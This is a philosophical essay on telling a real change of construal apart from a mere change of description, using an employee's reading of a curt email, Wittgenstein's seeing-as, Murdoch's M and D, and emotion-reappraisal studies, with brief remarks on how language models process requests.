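# Seeing a situation differently and merely describing it differently

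## Construals, descriptions and how they come apart

A construal is a way of seeing a situation by understanding one thing in terms of another, as when someone takes a silence as a snub or a noise downstairs as a burglar. A description is the words a person uses for a situation, whether aloud, on paper or in thought. Construals and descriptions usually change together, but one can change without the other, and then it is hard to tell whether someone sees the situation differently or only describes it differently.

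Suppose an employee spends weeks on a long report and sends it to her supervisor for approval. He replies only, "Fine. Send it." She takes this as contempt. A colleague reads the message and invites her to call it haste instead, saying that the supervisor had a busy afternoon and only a minute for the report. She answers, "All right, he was in a hurry." Her answer is a restatement, a new description of the same situation given because someone asked for it. It doesn't show whether she also sees the message differently.

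### Seeing one thing as another

The duck-rabbit is the usual illustration of how a person can come to see a thing differently when the thing itself hasn't changed. It is a simple drawing of a head that a viewer can see as a duck's or as a rabbit's. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who made it famous, used it to ask how seeing differs from interpreting. Dinishak, in *Embracing the In-Betweenness of Aspect-Perception’s Normative and Evaluative Dimensions*, describes how a viewer who saw the lines on the left as a bill comes to see them as a pair of ears. The viewer knows that the drawing hasn't changed, yet sees it differently, and cannot see both animals at once. Philosophers use the term "seeing-as" for perceiving a thing under one aspect rather than another.

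How someone reads the parts of the supervisor's message depends on how they see the whole. In the drawing, the lines look like a bill because the whole figure looks like a duck; the viewer doesn't see a bill first and infer the duck from it. Similarly, someone who sees contempt in the supervisor's three words reads "Fine" as a shrug and "Send it" as "get this off my desk", while someone who sees haste in the same words reads "Fine" as approval and "Send it" as permission to go ahead.

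The comparison is limited by a difference in what the viewers believe. A person who knows the duck-rabbit says "I see it as a duck", but does not conclude that it is a duck. Dinishak contrasts this with someone who mistakes a bird for a plane. Onlookers may say that he sees the bird as a plane, but he just says "It's a plane!", because for him there is only one thing to see. The employee is at first much more like him. Her first thought is "that was contempt", not "I see it as contempt". She learns that the message can be taken another way only when her colleague suggests it, and even then she may understand the suggestion without being able to see the message that way.

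Dinishak also points out that people can fail to follow the instruction "See X as Y". The shape of the duck-rabbit limits what anyone can see in it. A viewer who claimed to see a skunk would make sense to others only if he could plausibly match parts of the figure to parts of a skunk. But saying the word "skunk" takes no skill, and he could say it whatever the drawing looked like. This difference is a large part of the reason for distinguishing construals from descriptions.

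### Emotions as concern-based construals

The philosopher Robert C. Roberts built a theory of emotion on this kind of seeing. He sketched it in a 1988 article, developed it in *Emotions: An Essay in Aid of Moral Psychology* (2003), and extended it to the moral life in Roberts (2013). The 2003 book defines construing as a kind of perceiving, brief or lasting, in which "one thing is grasped in terms of something else" (quoted in Snow 2004, *Roberts, EMOTIONS*). Roberts holds that emotions are the construals based on a concern, which is something a person cares about and which can make a situation matter to them. He counts desires and aversions as concerns, along with the attachments and interests that give rise to many of them.

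Roberts (1992), in *Emotions as Access to Religious Truths*, gives an example of gratitude. While he is away on business, a neighbour covers his tomato plants on a cold night, and he feels grateful. Five propositions fix what he calls the terms of this construal: the neighbour covered the plants; this did them good; he meant it kindly; he is someone it is good to be indebted to; and the well-being of the plants is important. The last two express how much the act and its author matter, and they bring concern into the construal. In gratitude, the five combine into a single experience of the neighbour as a man who has done something good and important. If Roberts fails to feel grateful, he thinks it is probably because he cares too little about the plants or the kindness, or dislikes being in the neighbour's debt, rather than because he overlooked the rescue.

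The employee's case has the same parts: her supervisor answered weeks of work with three words, he thereby treated the work as beneath his attention, he is to blame for that, and his regard for her work matters to her. If she is angry as well as hurt, then on Roberts's schema for anger she also sees him as culpable in an important matter and as deserving to suffer for it, and sees herself as entitled to condemn him. Snow objects that this schema fits justified anger better than anger in general, and it does seem a lot to attribute to someone briefly irritated by an email.

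The colleague's suggestion of "haste" addresses the disregard and the blame, and leaves the three words and her care for her work unchanged. The hurt could also end if she stopped caring what this supervisor thinks. She might then see the message as contemptuous in the way a stranger reading over her shoulder would, and feel very little. As Cohen (2014) says in *Roberts, EMOTIONS IN THE MORAL LIFE*, the concerns are what make the perception evaluative. So a person's feelings can change because what they care about has changed, even if they interpret the other party's conduct the same way.

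Concerns are the least settled part of the theory, and Snow finds it hard to say exactly what they are. Tappolet, in *ROBERTS, ROBERT C. Emotions*, notes that Roberts at one point describes concerns as dispositions to have emotions. If that is all they are, his definition of emotions as concern-based construals is circular. She also doubts that construals form a single kind, since Roberts includes both the fear of heights, which a person can have without any articulate thought, and a form of Christian love that requires a good deal of doctrine. The circularity objection applies to the definition of emotion, so someone could accept the objection and still distinguish seeing contempt from saying "contempt". The doubt about unity is harder to set aside, because if construals are of several kinds, evidence that reveals a change in one kind may miss a change in another.

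### Neither a belief nor a sentence

Roberts holds that people can construe a thing in terms they do not believe, so the employee may see her supervisor as despising her work without believing that this is so. He compares this to a stick standing in water, which looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight. His example from emotional life is a parent who gets angry at a two-year-old. In her anger she sees the child as responsible for what it did, though she would deny that a two-year-old is responsible for anything. The employee could likewise be persuaded that the cause was haste and still see what seems to be a snub. Defenders of the theory rely heavily on such emotions, which outlast a change of judgment.

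A person can also believe a description without seeing the situation that way. Roberts mentions colour-blind people, who usually know that the top and bottom lights of a traffic signal differ in colour but cannot see the difference. Similarly, the employee might learn from the supervisor's assistant that the supervisor wrote the message while running for a train. She would then have excellent grounds for believing that he wrote it in haste, and might believe it firmly, without the message looking any different to her.

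Martha Nussbaum, whose theory treats emotions as judgments of value, draws the line less firmly. She accepts that emotions involve seeing one thing as another but, according to Lacewing, she thinks it is not always easy or desirable to separate seeing something as dangerous from believing that it is. She is surely right about the difficulty in many ordinary cases. Most people who see an insult also believe that there was one, and nothing in their behaviour would show which of the two caused it. The examples of the stick and the angry parent show that the two can separate, but not how often they do.

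A construal is not a sentence either, not even one that a person says silently to herself. Roberts states the content of emotions in propositions, as with the tomato plants, but Tappolet notes that the person who has the emotion need not have the defining proposition in mind. On this theory, babies and animals have emotions even though they have no language. Cohen explains that Roberts can allow for this because he takes emotions to be perceptions, whereas thoughts might well depend on language.

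A construal is also not, in Roberts's words, "an interpretation laid over a neutrally perceived object", a line that Yip quotes with approval in *Emotion as High-Level Perception*. Yip gives the example of his kitchen table, where he sees apples and tomatoes, not merely blotches of red and brown. Likewise, the three words looked contemptuous to the employee when she opened the message; she did not read them as neutral and then add the contempt.

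It remains unclear what form the content of a construal takes if it is not sentences. Lacewing, in *Review of Roberts, R. Emotions*, finds Roberts undecided, since he says both that a propositional wording is compelling for many human emotions and that construals lack a propositional character. According to Lacewing, the arguments Roberts gives for propositions support only the weaker claim that an emotion has a structure, with an object, some grounds and a concern, which an observer can put into concepts even where the subject cannot. This weaker claim is enough for the employee's case, because her way of seeing the message has parts that a sentence can pick out, though she can have it without the sentence.

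### Four combinations

Since her description and her construal can each change or stay as they were, the colleague's suggestion can turn out in four ways.

| Description | Construal | The employee after the colleague's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | She says "No, that was contempt", and contempt is what she sees. |
| Changed | Unchanged | She says "He was in a hurry", and the message looks as contemptuous as before. |
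| Unchanged | Changed | She goes on telling people "He gave my report three words", as she has all morning, but she now sees a busy man's approval in them. |
| Changed | Changed | She says "He was in a hurry", and she sees a message written in a hurry. |

A person's construal can easily change while her description stays the same. An employee who says of her supervisor, "He gave my report three words," can keep that sentence when she goes from seeing his reply as a snub to seeing it as a quick go-ahead, because it is true either way. Pride can also keep a description in place. If she has told half the office that her supervisor despises her, she may go on saying so for a day or two after she has stopped seeing contempt in his reply.

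The hardest cases are the two in which she says "He was in a hurry". Because the wording is identical, anyone judging by the sentence alone would have to give both the same verdict, and would be wrong about one of them.

Knowing that she is sincere does not help much. She may believe that he was in a hurry and still see a snub, just as someone looking at a straight stick half in water believes it is straight and still sees it as bent. Haste is also compatible with contempt. She may think he was in a hurry "because nothing I write is worth five minutes of his time", in which case the new description has become part of the old construal.

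The colleague could ask her whether she now sees the message differently. Her answer would be another description, this time of herself, and she could give it as readily as the first, again because somebody wanted it. It could also be mistaken. On Lacewing's account of the book, Roberts holds that to feel an emotion is to construe oneself as being in a certain emotional state, and that people can get this wrong. Tappolet denies that anyone could feel angry without being angry; in her view, the person who goes wrong has a false belief about what she feels. On either view, the colleague could get an honest "yes, I see it now" that is false.

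### Four marks, and what a language model is

Better evidence has to come from something other than the words the colleague asked for. There are four possible marks, meaning evidence that a construal has changed and not only a description. The first is persistence. The employee still takes the message as haste the next morning, when the colleague has gone and nobody is asking. The second is a shift in salience, which is how strongly each feature of the situation draws her attention. She now notices when he sent the message more than the missing thanks. The third is unprompted inference. She draws conclusions that nobody asked for and that the word "haste" does not state, such as that he will have proper comments once the week is over. The fourth is a change in feeling and motivation. The hurt eases, and she no longer wants to avoid him in the corridor.

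The same question arises about language models, which will restate almost any situation when a user asks. A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Its context is the text it has at any moment, including the user's request and its own earlier words. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes the context. They depend on both the context and the model's parameters, a very large set of stored numbers that its developers adjusted during training. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the parameters, so it can affect later conversations even when their context contains nothing from that training. Asking a model to call the supervisor's message hasty changes the context, and therefore the activations,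 but not the parameters.

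## Whether seeing-as is more than a readiness to describe

A sceptic could agree that the employee's answer, "He was in a hurry", proves little, and still doubt that seeing the message as hasty involves more than words. Perhaps she sees it that way if "hasty" is the word that would come to her without steering. A construal would then be a kind of description that a person is ready to give.

*Wittgenstein on Seeing and Interpreting* (1975) includes a version of this idea, using a figure that can be seen as the letter F or as its mirror image. Unlike the duck-rabbit, the figure does not depict two different things, so it is hard to say how the two ways of seeing it differ. One might explain the difference by what the viewer would say. If he sees an F, he would call it an F unless he had some reason to think otherwise. This proposal handles the employee's case fairly well, since she said "hurry"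 because her colleague wanted her to and would otherwise still have said "contempt".

Wittgenstein considers nearly the same proposal in Part II of *Philosophical Investigations*, using a picture of a sphere that seems to float in the air. He asks whether a person sees the sphere as floating if that is simply the description that comes to mind first. He answers that it might come to mind first for other reasons, such as being the conventional description. In an office where everybody calls the supervisor's short emails "hasty", a new employee would soon think of that word first, but she could still feel brushed off by every email.

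### Interpreting and seeing

Wittgenstein's account of the difference starts from a line drawing of a cube that appears several times in a textbook. The text is about a different thing each time: a glass cube, an upturned open box, a wire frame, and three boards that meet at a corner. Each time, the text supplies an interpretation of the drawing. But the reader can also see the drawing as each of these things, and Wittgenstein asks how anyone can see a thing according to an interpretation.

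One answer is that "I see it as a box" reports a visual experience indirectly, by naming the interpretation that usually goes with it. Wittgenstein objects that the speaker should then also be able to refer to the experience directly, as he can speak of red without calling it the colour of blood. But he has no direct way to refer to the experience of seeing the figure as a box.

Wittgenstein then asks whether he really sees something different each time or only interprets what he sees in a different way. He is inclined to say that he sees something different, for two reasons. The first is that interpreting is thinking, which is something a person does, whereas seeing is a state. A reader can start interpreting a diagram and give up halfway, but he can't get halfway through seeing it as a box. The second reason is that people who interpret form hypotheses, which may prove false. A reader who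 interprets the drawing as a box may turn the page and learn that the author meant a wire frame. This would not show that he had been wrong to say "I am seeing it as a box". Nobody can verify that statement any more than they can verify "I am seeing bright red".

The employee's two possible remarks differ in the same way. "He was in a hurry" is a hypothesis that the supervisor's diary could refute, but nothing in the diary could refute "It reads like a brush-off to me."

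Wittgenstein's example of a change of aspect is suddenly noticing one face's likeness to another. The viewer sees that the face has not changed, yet he sees it differently. People often change their minds about things that haven't changed, but merely forming a new hypothesis about a face doesn't involve this double experience. The viewer can't have seen a new shape or colour either, because exact drawings he made before and after noticing the likeness would be the same.

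Seeing-as does not require that moment, however. Child, in *Wittgenstein, Seeing-As, and Novelty*, distinguishes a change in experience from an experience of change. The employee might reread the message after a two-week holiday and find it friendly, without remembering that it ever struck her otherwise. Her experience of the message would have changed without her experiencing the change. Child also cites evidence that young children see an ambiguous picture as a rabbit when it is among rabbits and as a duck when it is among ducks, but cannot see it switch. The employee's construal may therefore have changed even if she never exclaims, "Oh, now I see it!"

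Wittgenstein's contrast establishes that "I see it as haste" and "I interpret it as haste" are different claims, open to different kinds of challenge, and that either can be true without the other. It leaves open what sort of state seeing-as is, and he warns readers not to assume they already know what "the state of seeing" means here. He says seeing-as is both like and unlike seeing. One difference is that seeing-as is subject to the will. It makes sense to tell someone to see a figure in a certain way, but not to see a leaf as green. The contrast also allows for interpretation to influence what people see. *Wittgenstein on Seeing and Interpreting* holds that a person can see a thing according to an interpretation without performing an act of interpreting. Years of working for curt men may have shaped how the message looks to the employee, even though she did not interpret it when she opened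 it.

### Seeming true

Wittgenstein's examples of seeing-as are mostly pictures, faces and tunes. Roberts extends the idea to offences, dangers and kindnesses. He holds that a construal of any of these is "a way the object presents itself" (quoted in Yip), not an added interpretation. He also requires that the construals that make up emotions seem true to the subject, though she need not believe them.

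This requirement separates construing a situation from entertaining a description of it. The employee can understand "He was in a hurry," work out what would follow from it, and say it aloud to be agreeable, while nothing about the message looks hurried to her. The difference is clearest when she has reason to think the thought false. She can drop a description she was only entertaining, but if the message looks contemptuous to her, she has to resist that appearance, and it may persist even after she does.

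A person can also do something between restating a situation and finding the new description true. *Reflecting on Language from "Sideways-on"* (Agam-Segal, 2012) describes seeing an aspect as trying out a concept on a thing without committing oneself to it. The viewer of the duck-rabbit connects "duck" with the drawing only for as long as he holds the two together. A man who looks in the mirror and suddenly sees his father's face is not committed to the view that he is his father, whereas a doctor who recognises the symptoms of malaria has made a judgment about the patient. The colleague may get the employee to see haste without commitment, as the man at the mirror sees his father. For a moment she glimpses a rushed man behind the three words and truthfully says, "I can see it that way", before the impression fades. She has done more than restate the situation, but haste has not come to seem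 true to her as contempt did.

Yip reports an objection from Dokic and Lemaire, who deny that value belongs to the appearance at all. They hold that perception presents only plain sensible features. A further mental process classifies a dog, say, as dangerous, and the frightened person only seems to perceive the danger. They could be right about how such appearances arise, but that would not help the sceptic. Even if some rapid process added the contempt to the three words, the employee did not add it by thinking, and she can't remove it by choosing another word.

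### M and D

The best-known example of a person coming to see another differently is from the philosopher Iris Murdoch's essay "The Idea of Perfection", which Jamieson (2020) retells in *The Case of M and D in Context*. A mother-in-law, M, believes that her son has married beneath him and finds her daughter-in-law, D, silly, vulgar and ill-mannered. M never lets this opinion show, and Murdoch stipulates that her conduct toward D is faultless throughout. M is also capable of self-criticism, and it occurs to her that she may be snobbish and narrow-minded. As she reflects, her view gradually changes, until she finds D "not undignified but spontaneous, not noisy but gay". M has acquired no new information, but Murdoch says that M is not deluding herself and has learned something about D.

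Murdoch aimed the example at a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* labels "existentialist/behaviorist". Jamieson finds two claims in it. The behaviourist claim is that thoughts and feelings never expressed in speech or action are in some sense unreal, and that nobody can speak of them intelligibly, because public rules fix what words mean. Anyone who accepts this must deny that M's change of mind matters morally, since her behaviour has not changed. The non-cognitivist claim is that moral words express attitudes to non-moral facts and do not describe anything. A non-cognitivist must therefore deny that M has learned anything of moral significance about D. Murdoch thought both denials were plainly wrong.

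Murdoch did not believe in inner experiences that come with their own descriptions, either. According to Jamieson, she thought people often have to struggle for the words. Her example is her own impression on reading John Clare's poem *Summer Images*, which she could convey only with metaphors of texture and movement. An accurate remark about the number of lines and the rhyme scheme would not have conveyed it. This counts against the proposal that seeing-as is a readiness to describe, because she took the poem in a definite way before she had a description ready. The sceptic might reply that she was at least ready to reject the wrong descriptions. But that is a different readiness, and he would still have to explain what she was judging the descriptions against.

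The American philosopher Stanley Cavell granted that M's perspective on D changes in Murdoch's example, but found no sign that M comes to see herself, and with that the possibilities of her world, in a new light, as Nora does in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. He therefore thought that the case does not generalise and is only one of "overcoming snobbery in a particular case". Jamieson concedes that the example can be read this way on its own, but draws a reply from Murdoch's other writings. M has to be humble enough to suspect herself, and she has to refine concepts such as "spontaneous", much as a person's idea of love changes between twenty and forty. In doing so, she changes more than her opinion of D.

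Cavell's doubt is about how far the change in M extends. Even if it extended only to D, M would still see D differently. But his doubt suggests a useful check, which is to compare M's reactions to D with her reactions to other people. If she now enjoys D's loud laugh but still finds the same laugh vulgar in a shop assistant, she may only have learned to make an exception for family.

Murdoch's example also doesn't separate seeing from describing. M's vocabulary changes along with her view, since Murdoch presents the new view as an exchange of one set of words for another. A second mother-in-law with equally good manners might decide, for her son's sake, to think of D as spontaneous. Whenever "vulgar" came into her head, she would correct it, and after a year "spontaneous" would come first. She would then treat D exactly as M does and describe her in the same words, even in private, but it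 would be odd to say that she had come to see D as M has. If seeing-as were a readiness to describe, there would be no difference between the two women. Both are invented, so the comparison can show what people are prepared to call a change in seeing, but not how often a change like M's has no effect on conduct.

### An experience, a cluster of dispositions or a representation

There are at least three accounts of what M has that the second mother-in-law lacks. They also differ on how the four marks (persistence, a shift in salience, unprompted inference, and a change in feeling and motivation) relate to a construal. A mark may define a construal, in which case anyone who has the mark has the construal. Or it may only be evidence of a construal, as a rash is evidence of measles, in which case someone can have either the mark or the construal without the other.

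The most natural answer is that a construal is an experience. Baz, in *Wittgenstein on Aspect Perception*, calls the noticing of an aspect "first and foremost and essentially" a perceptual experience. On this account, D's laugh, which used to grate on M, now sounds gay to her, while the second mother-in-law still hears a grating laugh and only describes it with the better word. All four marks are then only evidence of the experience. Baz expects the aspect a person sees to show normally in how she responds and behaves, which allows for exceptions like M, whose manners hide it.

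This gives the verdict on M that Murdoch wanted, but it does not explain how M's view can last. Baz himself argues that aspects in Wittgenstein's sense only dawn and pass, because a person sees one only while she attends to the thing in a particular way. M presumably doesn't go back to despising D whenever her attention turns to something else. Something must carry over from one visit to the next, and it can't be an experience that M has only while she attends to D.

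Wittgenstein was suspicious of inner objects more generally. He advised his readers to imagine that such an object constantly changes, but that they never notice because their memory constantly deceives them. If D's laugh sounded different to M every day, and M's memory changed to match, the difference would not affect anything M thought or did about D, so it is hard to see why it should matter to how she sees D. Gomes, in *Iris Murdoch*, also points out that Murdoch repeatedly called her talk of vision a metaphor. On a less literal reading that he considers, M's vision is a sensitivity to what D is like, shaped by M's concepts and upbringing, and M would keep this sensitivity even while asleep.

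On a second account, a construal is a cluster of dispositions to notice, expect, feel, act and speak in certain ways. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes what she calls perspectives in similar terms. The readiness to describe is one of these dispositions, and the sceptic mistook it for the whole cluster. Much of the material for this account is in Wittgenstein, though he never offers it as a theory. He calls belief a kind of disposition, which lasts whether or not the believer is putting it into words. He also looks to "fine shades of behaviour" for the difference between seeing a picture and merely knowing what it represents. Someone who only knows what it represents reads it like a blueprint. If a person instead glimpses a pictured animal with an arrow through its neck, they may draw it very badly afterwards, but they will still draw an animal pierced by an arrow.

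On this view, the marks together define a construal. Anyone who has enough of them, strongly enough, sees D as spontaneous, and no hidden fact could make this false. M is a problem only for a version that counts outward behaviour alone, because that version implies that nothing has happened to her, the conclusion Murdoch ridiculed. The marks therefore have to include tendencies that need not show in behaviour. M now remembers D's visits with pleasure, expects D to be good with children, and minds when a neighbour calls D common, while the second mother-in-law still notices D's grammar first and is still relieved when D leaves.

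The dispositional account has a problem when M loses one of these tendencies for a reason that has nothing to do with D. If she takes a sedative that flattens all her feelings for a week, the account implies that she loses part of her way of seeing D for that week. It seems more accurate to say that she sees D as before but can't respond. Child raises a related difficulty when he asks whether a person who had learned new concepts and used them competently would be any worse off if her experience of the world stayed the same. If a construal consists only of dispositions, and she has them all, then nothing is missing from it. Many people will feel that something is missing, but they have trouble saying what it is without mentioning another disposition.

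The remaining answer is that a construal is an internal representation that guides thought. Something in M represents D as spontaneous, and because it does, M notices certain things, draws certain conclusions and feels a certain warmth. Yip defends a similar view of emotions, based on their role in a person's mental life. Like perception, emotions represent features of the world, let people respond to them and justify beliefs about them, though the underlying mechanisms may differ from those of eyesight. On this account of construal, each of the four marks is evidence rather than part of the definition, because each is an effect that something else could block or imitate. The definition requires only that the representation guide thought, so a representation of D as spontaneous that had no influence on M's thinking would not be a construal.

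This account fits the two women best. M's representation of D has changed, but her manners keep the change from affecting her conduct, as they once did with her contempt. The second mother-in-law still has her old representation of her daughter-in-law and has added a rule about which words to use. The account explains why the marks would tend to appear together in M, and why the sedative could remove one and leave the others. If the account is right, the second mother-in-law's old view will slip out when she is too tired to apply the rule.

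The explanation depends on such a state existing, however, and nobody can check this by looking. Wittgenstein saw that looking alone would not settle the matter. He imagines a physiologist who finds that a viewer's eyes follow one path when he sees a figure one way and another path when he sees it the other way. The physiologist has introduced a new criterion for seeing, which may hide the old problem but does not solve it. He had to rely on what viewers said and did to learn which path goes with which way of seeing. Someone who found a state in M's brain would likewise need the marks to show that it represented D's spontaneity and not, say, M's resolve to be fair. Some philosophers go further and hold that to credit a person with a representation is only to say that her behaviour fits a certain pattern. On their view, the third account is no different from the second.

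With people it seldom matters which account is right, because their experiences, dispositions and representations usually change together. The accounts would give different answers about a being that showed all four marks but had no experiences. If construals are experiences, it would have no construals. If they are clusters of dispositions, it would have them, and if they are representations, it would have them provided that a representation was producing the marks.

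## Persistence after the request has ended

M's new view of D, whatever it consists in, lasts from one visit to the next. The employee's colleague could look for similar persistence. He asked her for a new description of the message on Monday and got one, so on Tuesday he could check whether she still takes the message as a sign of haste. But a construal can persist in three ways, and some are better evidence than others that a person sees the situation differently.

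A new way of seeing a situation can last without effort. On Tuesday the employee still reads the message as hurried, without trying to. Another employee might have to tell herself "he was in a hurry" whenever she thinks of the message, because otherwise the contempt comes back. *Getting Over It* (Denny, Inhoff and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone who runs into an ex after a bad breakup. The old feelings may still be there, may take continued effort to subdue, or may be gone, and only in the last case has the person got over it.

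A construal can also return when the person meets the situation again without instructions. Three weeks later, the employee searches her inbox for the report and the supervisor's message comes up. She hasn't thought about it since, so she hasn't been trying to maintain the new construal, and her colleague isn't there to prompt her. If the message strikes her as a busy man's go-ahead, the new construal has returned.

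Finally, a construal can survive a challenge. Suppose someone tells the employee that the supervisor wrote half a page of praise for another person's report that same afternoon. The employee may still see haste, or she may go back to seeing contempt before the speaker has finished.

One kind of persistence can occur without the others. The employee might see haste in the message every time she comes across it, but stop once somebody questions that reading. A stubborn person might defend "haste" against everyone in the office, but have to make an effort to believe it after leaving.

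### Meeting the same pictures again

Most of the experimental evidence concerns the later encounter and comes from research on reappraisal, which means deliberately reinterpreting a situation to change the emotion it causes. Participants reappraise a set of pictures and later see the same pictures without being asked to reappraise them.

In *Previously reappraised*, MacNamara, Ochsner and Hajcak (2011) supplied the interpretations themselves. They showed 29 students 50 neutral and 50 unpleasant photographs, and played a neutral or a negative description before each one. For one picture, the description said either that people were boarding an early flight or that terrorists had targeted the plane with a bomb. Pictures that had a neutral description in one version of the task had a negative one in the other, so differences between the pictures could not explain the results. The researchers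 then fitted sensors to record the students' brain activity and chatted with them about their classes to keep them from dwelling on what they had heard. About half an hour after the first viewing, the students saw all 100 pictures again without descriptions and rated each one.

The descriptions still had a large effect. On a nine-point scale where higher numbers mean more pleasant, neutral pictures averaged 5.28 if they had come with a neutral description and 3.52 if they had come with a negative one. The second group was rated about as unpleasant as unpleasant pictures with a mild description, which averaged 3.47. Partial eta squared was .66, which means that the descriptions accounted for about twice as much variation in the ratings as the random error they were tested against. It was also .66 for ratings of emotional intensity. The descriptions had less effect on the brain recordings.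 Only one of the seven components that the researchers tested differed with the earlier description (partial eta squared .30), and the size of this difference did not track the change in the ratings.

In an earlier experiment with the same pictures and descriptions, the team had people give their ratings straight away. Compared with that experiment, the effect on pleasantness was only slightly smaller after half an hour, down from about 1.5 points to 1.3, but the effect on emotional intensity fell from about 2.1 points to 1.3.

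These results are good evidence that a description can affect how people respond to a picture after the description has gone, but weaker evidence that it changes how they construe the picture. MacNamara and colleagues leave open whether the effect depends on remembering the descriptions. The students also heard each description before they first saw the picture, so they had no earlier construal to give up, whereas the employee had already seen contempt. Some descriptions also gave the students new facts, so a student who believed that terrorists had targeted a plane had a reason to find its picture grim.

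An experiment by Hermann et al. is closer to the employee's case, because the participants had to reinterpret aversive pictures for themselves. At other times they distracted themselves by imagining a particular neutral situation. Both methods reduced negative feelings during the task. The participants saw the pictures again a day later, without instructions. Only reinterpreting a picture to feel better about it had a lasting effect on their feelings, according to the summary in *Should we keep some distance from distancing?* (Diers, Dörfel and colleagues, 2021). If the employee felt better on Monday only because her colleague had taken her mind off the message, she would probably feel the snub again when she next opened it.

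### Looking for continued effort

A person who feels better at the later encounter may be reappraising again. Experimenters have tested for this by measuring activity in the amygdala, which responds strongly to emotionally arousing images, and in the frontal and parietal regions that people use to regulate their emotions. If the amygdala still responds less to a picture while the frontal and parietal regions show little activity, the change has probably lasted without further effort.

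*The Temporal Dynamics of Voluntary Emotion Regulation* reports this pattern ten minutes after a task in which people had detached themselves from negative pictures. Nobody reported detaching themselves again when the pictures reappeared, and the pictures appeared too briefly and unpredictably to make that likely.

Denny and colleagues tested whether the effect of reappraisal lasts a week. Their participants practised distancing, which means looking at an image as a detached observer or imagining that the event happened far away or long ago. They did this for 36 negative images, three times each on the first day and once each on the second, when they also distanced themselves once from 36 new images. For comparison, they merely looked at other images equally often. A week later, they viewed images from every condition in a scanner, with no instruction except to keep their eyes on them. In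 the 17 people whose data the researchers analysed, the right amygdala responded less to images reappraised four times than to all the other negative images, including those merely looked at four times. A single reappraisal had no detectable effect after a week.

The test of whether repetition mattered gave F(1, 48) = 5.22, which corresponds to a partial eta squared of roughly .10. Even this is probably too high, because the researchers chose the region of the amygdala partly because it showed the difference they were testing. They found no sign of continued control by the prefrontal cortex, but with 17 people they could easily have missed a modest effect.

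Later experiments make the result look less secure. Diers and colleagues tested 46 people in 2021, 30 of them again after a week, and found a change in the opposite direction. Ten minutes after the task, the amygdala responded more strongly to negative pictures people had distanced themselves from than to those they had let themselves react to. After a week, the right amygdala still responded more to the distanced pictures overall, though not to the negative ones taken separately. In *Short- and long-term effects of emotion up- and down-regulation*, Diers, Gärtner and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with 47 new people, 30 of whom returned after a week. They found no overall effect of the earlier instruction at either delay, though with 30 people they could have detected only a medium-to-large effect after a week.

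The 2023 result conflicts less with the main finding of Denny and colleagues than it seems to. They also found no lasting effect after a single reappraisal, and the 2023 experiment did not have people practise on the same pictures over several days. The 2023 result does conflict with the reduced response after ten minutes reported in *The Temporal Dynamics of Voluntary Emotion Regulation*. The increase found in 2021 is harder to explain, and Diers and colleagues leave the question open.

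Even a reliable effect of distancing would be weak evidence that people had come to see something different in a picture. Participants in both Dresden experiments were told not to give the pictures a different meaning. Distancing may weaken only the concern, so the employee would care less about the contempt but still see it.

Amygdala activity may also be a poor measure of what people feel. Diers and colleagues describe another experiment by Hermann's group, in which people saw pictures again a week after reinterpreting them. The participants reported weaker negative feelings, yet their amygdalas responded more strongly. Zehtner, Neudert and colleagues (2023), in *Weathering the storm of emotions*, found a similar mismatch using electrical recordings of brain activity. They had 57 people reinterpret some aversive pictures and distance themselves from others, six times each. Half an hour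 later, the participants still felt less negative about these pictures, but their brain responses showed no lasting effect.

When people encounter a situation again, their reports often reflect their earlier reinterpretation of it, at least for a day and perhaps for a week. Brain measures have not yet shown whether this takes continued effort. None of these experiments challenged the participants' reinterpretations, so they provide no evidence about the third kind of persistence.

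### A brief aspect and a lasting slogan

A construal need not persist. Someone looking at the duck-rabbit may see the rabbit for a second and never again, but he still saw it. Likewise, the employee may glimpse a rushed man only once. If her colleague finds no trace of this on Tuesday, he can conclude that her way of seeing the message hasn't changed permanently, but not that she was only being polite on Monday.

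A lasting construal may also fail to appear sometimes, because what people see depends partly on the surroundings, as it did for the children in Child's example. If the employee reads the message among several curt refusals from the same man, it may look contemptuous to her that day, even though on most days she would have seen it as hasty.

Persistence does not guarantee a construal either. Suppose a poster by the office lift has read "Short emails save everyone's time" for six years. The employee knows it by heart and will probably still know it when she retires. Whenever she opens a three-word reply, she thinks of the poster but still feels brushed off.

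Her slogan has all three kinds of persistence. It lasts without effort, since she couldn't forget it if she tried. It comes back whenever she reads a short email. It also survives challenges better than most construals would, because nothing she could learn about her supervisor's afternoon would refute a general remark about emails. If the return of the words were enough, she would count as seeing the message as considerate.

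### Why the later encounter tells more

Effort doesn't reliably distinguish a construal from a slogan. With practice, the second mother-in-law could say "spontaneous" without effort, but D's laugh sounded the same to her as before. A construal can also take effort, as when a viewer has to concentrate to keep seeing the rabbit.

Whether a belief survives a challenge mostly shows how firmly a person holds it. If the employee learns that her supervisor spent the afternoon playing golf, she ought to stop believing that he was in a hurry, and if she really saw his message as hasty, she may well stop seeing it that way too. That would not show that she never did. Someone who was merely repeating "he was in a hurry" might find it easier to continue. The same problem arises when experimenters argue with a language model to see whether it will withdraw a statement. A challenge is more informative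 when it makes the employee say what in the message looks hasty to her, but the evidence then comes from what she notices and infers rather than from her persistence.

The later encounter is the best test of the three because it removes the most obvious reason for the new description, the colleague's request. If the message turns up in the employee's inbox three weeks later and now reads to her like a quick go-ahead, politeness can't be the reason. She might still be remembering the colleague's phrase, as she remembers the poster, so the test is much better at detecting compliance than memory. To know whether she sees haste in the message or only remembers it being described that way, one would have to know how the message struck her before any phrase came to mind.

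Asking her the same question again would be less informative. If the colleague says on Tuesday, "So do you still think he was in a hurry?", he renews the request and reminds her of her first answer, which she may repeat to avoid seeming fickle. MacNamara and colleagues took no ratings at the first viewing, partly because students might have felt a need to make the two sets agree. Zehtner and colleagues did collect ratings throughout the reappraisal task, so a wish to be consistent could explain some of the lasting effect they found. Earlier ratings can also make an effect look less lasting. *Regulating the blink* discusses an experiment in which the effect of reappraisal on ratings had disappeared after 30 minutes, and suggests that rating each image straight after the task may have exaggerated the difference at first and reduced it later.

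Timing also matters for brain measures, because a weaker response to a picture during the task may only reflect the mental load of reappraising it. *Working Memory Load Reduces the Electrocortical Processing of Negative Pictures* found that people later rated negative pictures as more arousing if they had first seen them under a high load rather than a low one.

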